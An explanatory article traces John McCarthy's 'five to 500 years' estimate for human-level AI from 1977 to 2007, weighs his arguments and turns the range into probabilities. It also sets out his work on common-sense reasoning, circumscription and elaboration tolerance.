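# John McCarthy's "five to 500 years" estimate for human-level AI

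## What McCarthy predicted, from 1955 to 2007

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician and computer scientist, and one of the founders of artificial intelligence. He chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Nilsson (2012) also credits him with inventing Lisp, which soon became the preferred programming language of AI researchers, and with founding the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. When people asked McCarthy how long it would take to build a machine as intelligent as a person, his stock answer was between five and 500 years. He was still giving that answer in a research journal at about the age of eighty, because he thought the job needed ideas nobody had yet had.

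McCarthy used "human-level AI" to mean programs that match people at solving problems and achieving goals in the world. This definition comes from *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, usually called his FAQ. A program can meet this standard without copying the brain. It also doesn't have to pass for a person in conversation, because McCarthy thought a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate one. Excelling at a single task isn't enough. He granted that chess programs played at grandmaster level, but thought they did it by substituting huge amounts of computation for understanding.

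McCarthy's own approach to human-level AI was logical AI. A logical AI program stores all its information as sentences in a language of mathematical logic. These sentences state general facts about the world, the facts of the program's current situation, and its goals. The program then chooses its actions by inference, much as a mathematician derives a theorem. For example, it would derive "go to the shop" from sentences stating that the shop sells milk, that the shop is open, and that the goal is to have milk.

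A neural network, by contrast, consists of many simple units, loosely similar to nerve cells, joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training on examples changes those strengths until the network produces the right outputs, and nobody writes the knowledge down as sentences. Deep learning, the method behind the leading AI systems of 2026, trains networks with many layers of these units. McCarthy knew of neural networks from the start, and he expected both the biological approach, which includes them, and his own to succeed eventually.

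### The wordings, 1977 to 2007

The range is older than the statements of it that survive in McCarthy's own files. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced it back as far as a 1977 article, in which McCarthy said that future work would require "conceptual breakthroughs" and added, "I believe it'll take five to 500 years." A 1978 article had him placing domestic robots "five to 500 years away". Both articles are other people's reports of his words, and the figure changed in some later retellings. By 1981 his old colleague Marvin Minsky was giving it as "four to 400 years", and he repeated that version in an interview published in 1997.

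The 1977 article is also the earliest source Muehlhauser gives for McCarthy's supposed remark about the problem, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. (The Manhattan Project was the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb.) Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. She also presents it as a resigned admission near the end of McCarthy's research career. That seems unlikely, because he published a paper on formalizing common sense in 1986 and another on reaching human-level AI in 2007. The saying fits his views well enough, but it is best treated as an attribution because no version written by McCarthy himself has turned up.

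McCarthy (1978), *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, does not include the "five to 500 years" range. It is an encyclopedia-style article in a file from his Stanford computer account, dated 9 May 1978. On timing, he wrote only that some scientists thought machines more intelligent than people were impossible, that others thought they were close to success, and that most would agree a "breakthrough" was needed before human-level intelligence.

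The earliest first-hand record of the range is from January 1987, in McCarthy's typed answers to questions for a two-part interview, *AI: The Second Wave* (1987). The interviewer asked what he foresaw over the next five to ten years and over the next fifty. McCarthy replied about human-level intelligence, "I can only say between 5 and 500 years", and noted that a century had passed between Mendel's work and the discovery of the genetic code.

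The rest of that answer, which is quoted less often, shows that he had no general objection to giving dates. He expected industrial robots with vision and programs for "heuristic classification", such as deciding whether to allow a credit card charge, to become economically important in five to ten years. He thought a program that could plan a person's errands would soon be feasible. He doubted that household servant robots would arrive within fifty years, which means by 2037. Anyone who gave human-level AI a good chance of arriving by the mid-1990s would presumably have expected robot servants well before then, so he seems to have included the "5" because he wouldn't rule it out, rather than because he expected it.

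In lecture slides dated 23 March 2004, McCarthy (2004) asked when human-level AI would come and answered, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." Just before that, he dismissed the idea that AI has a Moore's law, the steady doubling seen in computer chips. He attributed the idea to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected rapid progress.

The last dated version of the estimate, and the fullest, is in the abstract of McCarthy (2007), *From here to human-level AI*, an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that human-level AI will be achieved, but that it almost certainly needs new ideas, so nobody can reliably predict a date: "maybe five years, maybe five hundred years". He added that he would "be inclined to bet on this 21st century", a preference he had not stated in the earlier versions.

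The FAQ is easy to cite by mistake as a source for the range. McCarthy revised it on 12 November 2007, the same year as the journal article, but its answer on timing gives no figures. He reported there that "most AI researchers" believe new fundamental ideas are required, and concluded that the date cannot be predicted. The 1978 article uses similar wording ("Most would agree"). Both pieces introduce the field to lay readers, and in both he attributed the belief that new ideas were needed to others and left out his numbers.

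The other mistake is to date the journal abstract's wording of the forecast to the 1990s. That wording is from 2007. An older version of the article, McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI*, is undated, but he cites a 1998 textbook in it and looks back over "almost 40 years" since a 1959 paper. This older version has neither the range nor the bet on the century. For the journal, McCarthy kept the old abstract nearly unchanged and put the forecast in front of it.

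### Hopes, goals and one bet

All of this comes from the second half of his career. The young McCarthy has a reputation for optimism, and the evidence for it mixes his hopes, project goals, and actual forecasts.

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) requested funding for the Dartmouth workshop in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for a two-month study by ten people to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They thought a "significant advance" was possible on one or more of these if a carefully selected group worked on it together for a summer.

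This was wildly hopeful, but the proposal contains no date for human-level AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count it among the five predictions they examine. They call it "wildly inaccurate", while allowing that at the time it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available. The verdict is a little harsh on a conditional statement whose condition failed. In McCarthy, *The Dartmouth Workshop*, a retrospective from October 2006, he recalled that the Rockefeller Foundation gave half the money requested. The participants came at different times, for different lengths of time, and stuck to their own research. No group ever worked on the problem together for a summer, so the proposal's claim never got the test it described. (Few people would now bet on the claim having come true if it had.)

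Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in a 1988 book that when McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963, its "then-plausible goal" was to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Muehlhauser quotes the sentence. This account is second-hand, but if accurate, it is by far the most optimistic one on record about McCarthy. However, a research goal is not a forecast, since people set goals they expect to miss, and "then-plausible" is Moravec's judgement twenty-five years later.

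In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) remembers finishing a thesis at McCarthy's laboratory in 1978 and disagreeing with McCarthy, who held that existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. McCarthy had been saying something close to this since 1955, when he and his co-proposers named programming, rather than machine capacity, as the major obstacle. On that view, human-level AI within a decade is at least conceivable, because it doesn't require new hardware.

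McCarthy also read Moravec's book before publication. His letter to Harvard University Press, filed as *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), recommended publishing it and said he found some of its ideas convincing and others not. The letter's file date is 31 December 1986, about two weeks before that of the "between 5 and 500 years" answer. So he may well have seen the sentence about the decade, though he may not have agreed with it.

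Only one of McCarthy's early forecasts had a date and money attached. In August 1968, at a cocktail party during an AI conference in Edinburgh, he lost a friendly game of chess to David Levy, then the Scottish champion, and said that a computer program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet him £500 that he was wrong. Donald Michie, the professor hosting the party, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) tells the story from the perspective of Levy, who won.

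Levy won the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating CHESS 4.7, which ran on a large mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. The museum puts the first computer victories over some of the top human players in the late 1980s, so McCarthy's ten-year forecast was off by roughly a decade. Still, his bet was not foolish. In an article of May 1978, a few months before time ran out, he reported that a program had won the Minnesota Open the previous year with a master-level performance. But the forecast was about chess, where the rules fix in advance everything that matters, so it is only indirect evidence of his optimism about AI in general.

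In 1973, after the bet but before the first known use of the range, McCarthy reviewed Sir James Lighthill's appraisal of AI, the report on which the British government based its decision to end support for the field at all but two universities. McCarthy was defending AI, but ten years after the Stanford project was founded, he conceded that AI research had "so far been only moderately successful", in a passage Nilsson quotes.

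### Whether he changed his mind

In 1984, the journalist George Johnson met McCarthy at an AI convention in Austin, where salesmen were promoting expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. McCarthy told him that progress had been "slower than I'd hoped" but "perhaps not slower than I expected". He said he had known the problems were difficult and had never thought them almost solved (Johnson 1984, *The State of the Art*, the first chapter of *Machinery of the Mind*). Nilsson's memoir similarly describes him as "always modest" in his assessment of progress.

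In the 2006 retrospective, McCarthy wrote that his "hope for a breakthrough towards human-level AI" was not realized at Dartmouth. This fits the disappointed hope he had described to Johnson, although it is a bigger hope than the one in the 1955 proposal, which mentioned an advance on one or more problems.

McCarthy's other remarks show that the distinction he drew for Johnson between hoping and expecting is too neat, at least for 1955. At a conference that same year, according to a history by Nilsson that Muehlhauser cites, McCarthy said that the workshop had failed to live up to his *expectations*, mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". (His written account from the same year gives a different main reason, the participants' separate research agendas.) In September 2007, in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy*, he told Nilsson that he had thought a lot of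 smart people could make substantial progress in a summer, which "turned out to be very much over optimistic".

Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy also once believed human-level AI itself was near, and that his earliest expectations resembled those of Minsky and Herbert Simon, another founder of the field. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". The guess is reasonable, but it rests on Moravec's sentence and the remark at the 2006 conference. A 1961 panel discussion, which Muehlhauser also reproduces, doesn't settle the question. In it, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who doubted that machines would do much thinking soon, that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static. McCarthy named no year, and Minsky was the one who started offering bets on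 what the computers of the day could do.

The evidence includes no statement by McCarthy himself, from before 1977, of when human-level AI would arrive, so there is no early date to compare with the range. It supports only a narrower conclusion: in 1955 he overestimated what could be done in a summer, in 1968 he overestimated how far computer chess would advance in ten years, and by 1977 he had stopped naming near dates for the hard part of the problem.

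After that, he hardly changed his estimate. He gave the same range in 1977, in 1987 and in the 2004 slides, counting from the present each time, so its lower end moved from 1982 to 1992 to 2009. Thirty years of research did not lead him to narrow the range. He may have kept it because he thought the decisive ideas were still missing, or because it was a good line.

McCarthy's bet on the 21st century narrows his "five to 500 years" estimate more than it seems to. If every year in that range had been equally likely in 2007, the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2100 would have been about 18 percent, and an even-money bet on the century would have been a poor one. If the chance had instead been spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that five to 50 years was as likely as 50 to 500, it would have been about 63 percent, and the bet would have been sensible. McCarthy never published a calculation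 of this kind, and he may just have been going with his gut. But if he meant both the range and the bet in that abstract, he must have thought the earlier years in the range considerably likelier than the later ones.

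## Why he thought no date could be given

McCarthy briefly argued against naming a date in *The Reality Club* (Sawyer and McCarthy, 2002), an online discussion of an essay by Kurzweil. He wrote that people will develop human-level AI but need fundamental conceptual advances to do it, so he disagreed with Kurzweil for putting a date on it. He repeated his range of five to 500 years and added that he doubted it would take the full 500. He did not explain there why existing methods would fall short, but he addressed that in his 2004 lecture slides and in the FAQ.

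### Why more of the same would not do

In the slides, McCarthy argued that human-level AI is possible because intelligence is a difficult scientific problem and people have solved many of those. He thought they could make computers do anything that people can do. This is closer to a statement of confidence than a proof. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing established that no algorithm can solve every problem in certain areas of mathematics, and the physicist Roger Penrose later used this in a well-known argument that computers can't do what people do. McCarthy replied in the FAQ that people can't solve every problem in those areas either, so a program wouldn't need to in order to match them.

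He then asked in the slides whether "more of the same" would be enough. He answered "No" to computers a thousand times faster, to more facts for Cyc (a large collection of common-sense facts written in logic), and to bigger neural nets.

McCarthy wrote most about computer speed. In the 2007 FAQ, he said he thought the computers of 30 years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reasoned that whenever people beat computers at a task, or computers need huge amounts of computation to keep up, the programmers must not understand the mental mechanisms involved. His example was Go. A human player divides a position into parts, analyses each part, and then works out how they interact. Go programs of the time couldn't do this and played very badly. Chess programs couldn't do it either, but they made up for it with thousands of times more computation than a person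 does, or many millions of times more in the case of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

Deep Blue is also a problem for this reasoning. It is good evidence that chess programmers lacked understanding, but because it won, it isn't evidence that they needed it. McCarthy partly conceded this in the slides, writing that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone gaining that understanding. If so, a lack of understanding doesn't show that existing methods will fail.

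McCarthy objected to adding facts because they would be "of the same kind". Johnson (1984), in *Thinking About Thinking*, reports that McCarthy hoped for a system of perhaps 100,000 rules at most, from which the endless variety of everyday situations would follow. Other researchers proposed compiling millions of separate if-then rules, but McCarthy thought describing common sense was subtler than that.

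He gave the least support for his claim about neural nets. He wrote in the FAQ that programs can learn only what their formalisms can represent, and that almost all learning systems could represent very little. The first point is true of any program. But finding out whether a bigger network could represent more takes experiments, and he cited none.

McCarthy concluded from these three denials that AI most likely needed fundamental new ideas, chiefly about how to represent and use common sense. He told the lecture audience that his own ideas were probably not enough. In his 1987 answers for *AI: The Second Wave*, he said that no one had even formulated some of the conceptual problems.

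### Why new ideas are hard to date

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that people can finish with enough effort and resources, and managers often estimate quite well how long it will take. Insight requires an unexpected idea, so its timing is much harder to predict. In these terms, McCarthy thought human-level AI needed insight, while forecasters who extrapolate from computer speed mostly assume that grind is enough.

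McCarthy's favourite comparison was with genetics. He told Johnson in 1984 that somebody might soon have a brilliant idea, in which case "all we lack is one Einstein", but that AI could also conceivably take as long as genetics had. Johnson counts about a century from Gregor Mendel's plant experiments to the discovery of DNA's double helix in 1953. In 1987, McCarthy ended the count at the genetic code, which biologists worked out in the 1960s. That later date fits "100 years" better.

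The comparison with genetics shows that a well-posed scientific question can stay open for a century. It doesn't show that the wait is unpredictable, and one case isn't enough to establish how long such waits usually are. Taken literally, it even implies a date of 2056, a century after the Dartmouth workshop. Difficulty also wasn't the only reason for the long wait in genetics, since biologists ignored Mendel's paper for about 34 years, until 1900.

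In *AI will be simple*, an undated recording, McCarthy suggests why the ideas might be slow to come even if they are simple. If AI takes 200 years, he says, the hardest part of the textbook to write will be explaining why nobody thought of it 200 years earlier. People are bad at observing their own mental processes, so they miss things that are "on the surface of our minds". His example is Gottfried Leibniz, who invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". George Boole invented that 150 years later.

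McCarthy also remarked in 2006 that people who estimate how long something will take count only the obstacles they can see. This explains well why forecasts in a young field come out too early. However, it supports later dates rather than no date, and a forecaster who knows about the bias can allow for it.

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. Twelve years later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous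 problem*. Someone who studied only number theory in 2014 could hardly have predicted this, though someone who also followed AI might have done a little better, at least towards the end. An insight that can't be predicted from within its own field may still depend on a tool whose progress people can measure.

### Turning the range into probabilities

It may still be possible to give a probability for when the missing idea will arrive, even if nobody knows what it is. Seismologists can't date the next large earthquake on a fault, but they can estimate the chance of one in the next thirty years. McCarthy concluded in 2007 that a date "cannot be reliably predicted", which doesn't rule out probabilities, and his bet on the 21st century was already a rough probability estimate.

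The table gives three ways to turn the 2007 range into probabilities. They are illustrations, not McCarthy's own figures.

| Reading, counted from 2007 | Chance by 2026 | Even chance by | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year from 5 to 500 equally likely | 3% | 2259 | 18% |
| Logarithm of the wait spread evenly from 5 to 500 years | 29% | 2057 | 63% |
| Constant rate, with a mean wait of 130 years | 14% | 2097 | 51% |

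On the logarithmic reading, human-level AI is equally likely to arrive during each doubling of the wait, such as from five to ten years or from ten to 20, with a probability of about 15 percent for each. This suits someone who doesn't know even roughly how long the wait will be. The median is 50 years, because 50 is ten times five and a tenth of 500.

Under the constant-rate reading, the breakthrough is like the decay of a radioactive atom. If it has not already happened, it has the same chance of happening each year, slightly under 0.8 percent, and the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is e^(−t/130). About 4 percent of the probability falls before five years and 2 percent after 500, so McCarthy's range covers nearly all of it. The mean of 130 years was chosen to fit his words. With a mean above about 134 years, the bet on the century would have had less than an even chance.

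Some evidence suggests that hard theoretical problems behave this way. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Bergal collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded how long each stayed open. The data closely fit a constant chance of resolution each year, with half the conjectures settled after 117 years, which implies a mean of about 169 years. With that mean, the chance of human-level AI by 2100 would be about 42 percent. But the sample is skewed, because people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and especially hard ones may be more famous. The data are also relevant only if the open problems of AI resemble those of mathematics.

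A constant rate would explain why McCarthy could give the same range in 1987 and 2007. If the yearly chance never changes, having already waited doesn't shorten the expected wait, just as a run of bad rolls doesn't make a six more likely on the next one. Twenty years without a breakthrough also wouldn't be surprising, since the chance of that is about 86 percent.

This defence implies that twenty years of research brought human-level AI no nearer, although McCarthy wrote in the 2007 abstract that there had been "important progress". It also works only if the yearly chance of success is known. If it isn't, each year without success is some evidence that the chance is low, so the estimate should get longer.

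The logarithmic reading doesn't justify repeating the range. Someone who held that reading in 1987 and then saw twenty years pass without success should have given human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2087. By starting the count again in 2007, McCarthy would have put that date at 2057, thirty years earlier, without saying what had made him more optimistic.

The estimate also depends on how many ideas are missing. Suppose AI needs three breakthroughs, one after another, and all three together take 130 years on average. The chance of getting them all within five years is about one in 4,000. So the "5" makes sense only if a single idea might be enough, which is the "one Einstein" case McCarthy described to Johnson. The "500" fits the slow progress he compared to genetics. He seems to have been unsure which to expect, and the range covers both. But twenty years without an Einstein should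 have made slow progress somewhat more likely, and a range without probabilities can't show that change.

### Whether so wide a forecast is worth anything

McCarthy's estimate is almost impossible to refute. The 1987 version would be wrong only if human-level AI arrived before 1992 or still didn't exist in 2487. Armstrong and colleagues define a prediction as a falsifiable statement that constrains what people expect, and this one barely does. But they also recommend looking for testable claims inside vague predictions, and McCarthy's argument contains several that are more informative than the range usually quoted. He said that neither a thousandfold increase in computer speed nor bigger neural nets would be enough, and either claim could prove badly wrong within a couple of decades.

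The range is also little help with planning. A government deciding how urgently to prepare for human-level AI needs to know how likely it is in the next ten or twenty years, and McCarthy never said. Some plans don't depend on that likelihood, though. In his 1960 article "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group's estimate that machines would be doing significant military thinking on their own by 1980. He reckoned that left five years to develop close partnerships between people and computers and 15 years to use them, then added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*. He thought the partnerships were worth building either way. McCarthy's range similarly supported his own plan to work on basic problems rather than on products with a short-term payoff.

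The strongest objection is that people who profess complete uncertainty may really be confident that nothing will happen soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says this was once true of him. In 2009 he told Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, that his uncertainty about its timing was "in the exponent" and that it could plausibly take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson still thinks he was right "in a sense" that no trend could be reliably projected to a date. But he says he was wrong to demand evidence only from people who expected dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay much the same.

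This applies to McCarthy only in part. He doubted that AI would take 500 years and was inclined to bet on this century, so he wasn't assuming that nothing would ever change. It fits his view of the near term better. On the logarithmic reading, there was a 15 percent chance of human-level AI between 2012 and 2017, but he doesn't seem to have taken that chance seriously in the 2007 abstract, which explained why progress had been slow. He also applied the uneven standard Aaronson describes. He wanted Kurzweil to justify a date but dismissed bigger neural nets with one word.

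People who did name dates had a poor record. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", as quoted by Open Philanthropy. That meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. McCarthy's range has the same form, 50 years multiplied or divided by ten, and his wider range was a much better judgement. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012. Over a third of them, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts did no better than anyone else. Given that record, it was useful for a founder of the field to say publicly that he didn't know.

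McCarthy's disagreement with Kurzweil is harder to judge. Kurzweil's argument in *The Singularity* (2001), the essay McCarthy answered in 2002, went beyond the Moore's law for AI that McCarthy dismissed in his slides. Kurzweil predicted that computing power and knowledge of the brain would both grow exponentially, so that engineers could copy the brain's methods within 30 years. In effect, he proposed that steady work could replace insight. McCarthy's reply was mostly about history. He argued that progress wasn't accelerating, because railways, the telegraph and anaesthesia had changed life more than the inventions of the 20th century had. He didn't claim that progress had to slow down, writing that "this is just how it worked out."

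That is a reasonable answer to a general law of accelerating progress, but it doesn't address computing power, which was growing exponentially. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050, a forecast that looks much more sensible in 2026 than it did in 2002.

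## What he thought was missing: common sense

McCarthy thought the new ideas AI needed were mostly about common sense, the everyday knowledge and reasoning that people use without noticing. In *From here to human-level AI*, he claimed that the key is to build systems that succeed in what he called the common sense informatic situation. McCarthy (2006) explained in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* that an informatic situation consists of the information available to a person, animal or program and the ways it can reason about that information. In the common sense informatic situation, the known facts are incomplete, many concepts have no exact definition, and the facts that may matter are not fixed in advance.

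People are in this situation most of the time. In one of McCarthy's examples, a woman shopping for dinner is at the butcher's counter when she thinks of her son, who likes steak and is flying in that afternoon. She decides to check that his plane is on time, so she needs to know how to get flight information from an airline, which nobody would include in a description of how to buy meat.

### Bounded problems and the barometer

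In a bounded informatic situation, by contrast, a person has already decided what to take into account. Astronomers often calculate orbits from gravity alone and ignore the gas that escapes from a comet. If the gas turns out to matter, they write a new theory. McCarthy thought that almost all AI programs worked like this, with a programmer choosing what to take into account and revising the program if something else turned out to matter.

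His standard example was MYCIN, a 1974 expert system that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. McCarthy wrote in the FAQ that, within its limits, it did better than medical students or practising doctors. But it had terms for things like bacteria, symptoms and treatments, and none for patients, death or events in time. A doctor therefore couldn't tell it that the last patient with the same symptoms had died. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning hard to extend beyond their original scope. A programmer could redesign MYCIN when its vocabulary proved too small, but nobody can redesign a person from outside, so people have to cope with new kinds of facts themselves. McCarthy thought human-level AI would have to do the same.

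He illustrated the difference with a physics exam question about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The intended answer is to read the barometer at the bottom and the top, then multiply the difference in mercury height by the ratio of mercury's density to air's. The ratio is about 11,000, so for a 50-metre building the readings differ by less than half a centimetre.

McCarthy listed six other answers:

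- Drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall.
- Compare its height and shadow with the building's shadow.
- Rappel down the building, using it as a measuring rod.
- Lower it to the ground on a string and measure the string.
- Offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height.
- Ignore it, count the storeys and multiply by ten feet.

An examiner could add all six to the marking scheme, but the next student might swing the barometer as a pendulum or sell it to pay a surveyor. Any fact that connects a barometer, a building or a person to a height could produce another answer, so the list has no obvious end. Even the answers that use physics depend on ordinary knowledge. If the barometer takes 3.2 seconds to fall, Galileo's law gives a height of about 50 metres, but only someone who knows about roofs and walls can tell whether it fell the whole way.

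McCarthy thought that adding probabilities doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to specify the possibilities they apply to. He also thought bounded theories were useful. The student is expected to infer that the barometer is only for measuring air pressure, which turns an open problem into a bounded one. McCarthy wanted a program that could set that boundary itself and change it when necessary.

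### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

Drawing such a boundary means assuming that nothing outside it matters, and a later fact may show that this is wrong. Ordinary mathematical logic can't handle this because it is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows after more facts are added. In nonmonotonic reasoning, a new fact can invalidate an old conclusion.

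McCarthy's method for this was circumscription, which assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. His 2004 slides apply it to flight. In plain English, the rules are:

1. A thing doesn't fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 1.
2. Every bird is abnormal in aspect 1.
3. A bird flies unless it is abnormal in aspect 2.
4. Every penguin is abnormal in aspect 2.
5. A penguin doesn't fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 3.

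Penguins are birds that can't fly. The numbered aspects keep the exceptions separate, so a penguin that counts as unusual in its ability to fly doesn't also count as unusual in whether it has feathers.

These rules alone don't show that a canary flies, because it might be abnormal in aspect 2 for some unknown reason. Circumscription adds the missing assumption. If E stands for all the rules and Ab for the set of abnormalities, it can be written as:

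E(Ab, flies) ∧ ∀Ab′ ∀flies′ [E(Ab′, flies′) → ¬(Ab′ < Ab)]

This means that the rules hold, and that removing one or more abnormalities without adding new ones would break a rule, even if we changed which things fly. Which things are birds and which are penguins stays fixed.

No rule makes a stone abnormal, so rule 1 applies and the stone doesn't fly. Rule 2 makes a canary abnormal in aspect 1, which cancels rule 1. Nothing makes it abnormal in aspect 2, so by rule 3 it flies. A penguin is abnormal in both aspects, which cancels rules 1 and 3, and by rule 5 it doesn't fly. As McCarthy stated in the slides, the things that fly are therefore exactly the birds that are not penguins.

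Suppose someone reports that a penguin called Percy is flying. This doesn't contradict the rules, because Percy may be abnormal in aspect 3. The program withdraws its conclusion that no penguin flies, without anyone having to rewrite a rule.

In the more familiar example, most people who are told only that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then change their minds when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. The version in the slides doesn't imply that Tweety flies, because it doesn't assume that Tweety isn't a penguin. The programmer can fix this by letting the set of penguins vary too, since being a penguin adds an abnormality. But the revised version also implies that the only penguins in the world are those the program has been given as facts.

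McCarthy (1985), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, noticed that if the set of birds can vary as well, and the program has no information about any particular bird, it concludes that there are no birds at all. He suggested listing what should vary in a separate database of policies, which he called "somewhat unsatisfactory". This is a serious gap because a person is again deciding what the program may reconsider, which human-level AI was supposed to decide for itself.

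In circumscription, the default that a bird can fly is a convention about what people need to say, so it would work even if most birds couldn't fly. McCarthy gave the example of a builder who delivers a bird cage without a top. The customer doesn't have to pay, even if he never said his bird could fly. But if the builder includes a top and the customer complains that it was a waste of money because his bird is a penguin, a judge will tell him that he should have mentioned it.

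McCarthy accepted that such reasoning leads to mistakes. In the 19th century, the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated from the earth's rate of cooling that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which was far too low. He had assumed that the only sources of heat were those he could infer from known science, but nobody yet knew about radioactivity. McCarthy thought scientists could not avoid this risk.

### Taking in new facts without starting again

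McCarthy tested these ideas on an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals will eat any missionaries they outnumber on either bank. The computer scientist Saul Amarel described each state of the puzzle with three numbers: the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000. Only 32 combinations exist, and a simple program can find a solution that takes 11 crossings.

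Most of the common sense needed for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle goes into reducing it to three numbers: the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to an "inventive dunce", who suggests walking to a bridge upstream. Told that there isn't one, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When someone shows him the solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. No finite list of exclusions would satisfy him. Circumscription excludes such possibilities by assuming that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the puzzle and common knowledge.

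People can also change the puzzle with a sentence, and others will understand the new version. McCarthy called this ability elaboration tolerance. In *Elaboration Tolerance* (2003), he collected about 20 variants, including these:

| Added sentence | Effect on the puzzle | Difficulty for a program |
|---|---|---|
| There is an oar on each bank, and two people need both to row. | Send a cannibal for the far oar, then solve the original puzzle. | Amarel's three numbers leave no room for oars. |
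| Everyone has a different hat, and they can swap. | None | The program must avoid searching through pointless swaps. |
| There are four missionaries and four cannibals. | No solution | The sentence contradicts the old one instead of adding to it. |
| One of the missionaries is Jesus Christ. | Four of each can cross. | The solver has to know that he could walk on water. |
| Three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. | The numbers of each can change. | Being a cannibal is no longer permanent. |

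The variant with Jesus shows what McCarthy wanted. Under his formula for the boat, a group can cross if it has one or two members. He could have edited the formula to leave Jesus out of the count, but he called this kind of editing "education by brain surgery" because it requires knowing exactly how the formula was written. He could also add a sentence saying that any group that can cross can still cross with Jesus. This leaves the formula unchanged, but he thought it seemed like a cheat because it doesn't mention walking on water.

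He wanted a logical language as tolerant as English is when combined with a reader's background knowledge, and he admitted that he hadn't found one. In 2006, he reported that another researcher, Vladimir Lifschitz, had handled nine of 19 variants with a program called the Causal Calculator. (McCarthy got one wrong himself. He wrote that with a boat for three, four of each could cross but not five, and Joohyung Lee showed that five could.)

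Nine out of 19 is real progress, but McCarthy had written the list in advance, so a program that passed all 19 might still fail on a twentieth. Similarly, a marking scheme that listed every known answer to the barometer question might miss a new one.

### Concepts without exact definitions

New facts are difficult for a program, and so is the vagueness of many concepts in them. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, and McCarthy thought there was no truth of the matter for many of them. Yet it is definitely true that Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed it in 1953, and that McCarthy never set foot on it. A program that needed to define the mountain first would never get to these facts.

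A chicken's welfare is even vaguer. Feeding a chicken helps it and wringing its neck harms it. But it is unclear whether it would be better off living in comfort until slaughter or escaping to risk starvation and foxes, and McCarthy thought no amount of research on chickens would settle the question. In his slides, he wrote the definite part as a formula:

Welfare(x, Result(Kill(x), s)) < Welfare(x, s)

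In McCarthy's example, a chicken x is worse off after being killed in situation s than before, even though its welfare in s may have no definite value. He called concepts like welfare approximate and thought trying to define them precisely was a waste of time.

Some vague terms become precise in a particular context. McCarthy wanted programs to treat contexts as objects they could reason about, so that they could use information from one in another. For example, General Electric's price for a jet engine might exclude spare parts, while the price in the US Air Force's database includes them. A program with this information could reconcile the two figures by adding the price of the parts to General Electric's. He also thought a human-level program would always have to be able to step outside its current context and question the assumptions behind it.

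Common sense requires some introspection. By about the age of five, a child who finds crayons in a box can remember having thought it contained sweets. McCarthy thought a program would similarly need to know about its own beliefs and whether it was using its thinking time well.

### Why he preferred logic

McCarthy preferred logic, although he thought it clear that people don't use it as their basic way of storing knowledge. In the slides, he called it the most awkward approach, "except for all the others that have been tried". His main reason was that if logical AI reached human level, researchers would understand how to represent the information a program needs to achieve its goals. Storing a program's beliefs as sentences also lets a programmer look for the false ones and correct them.

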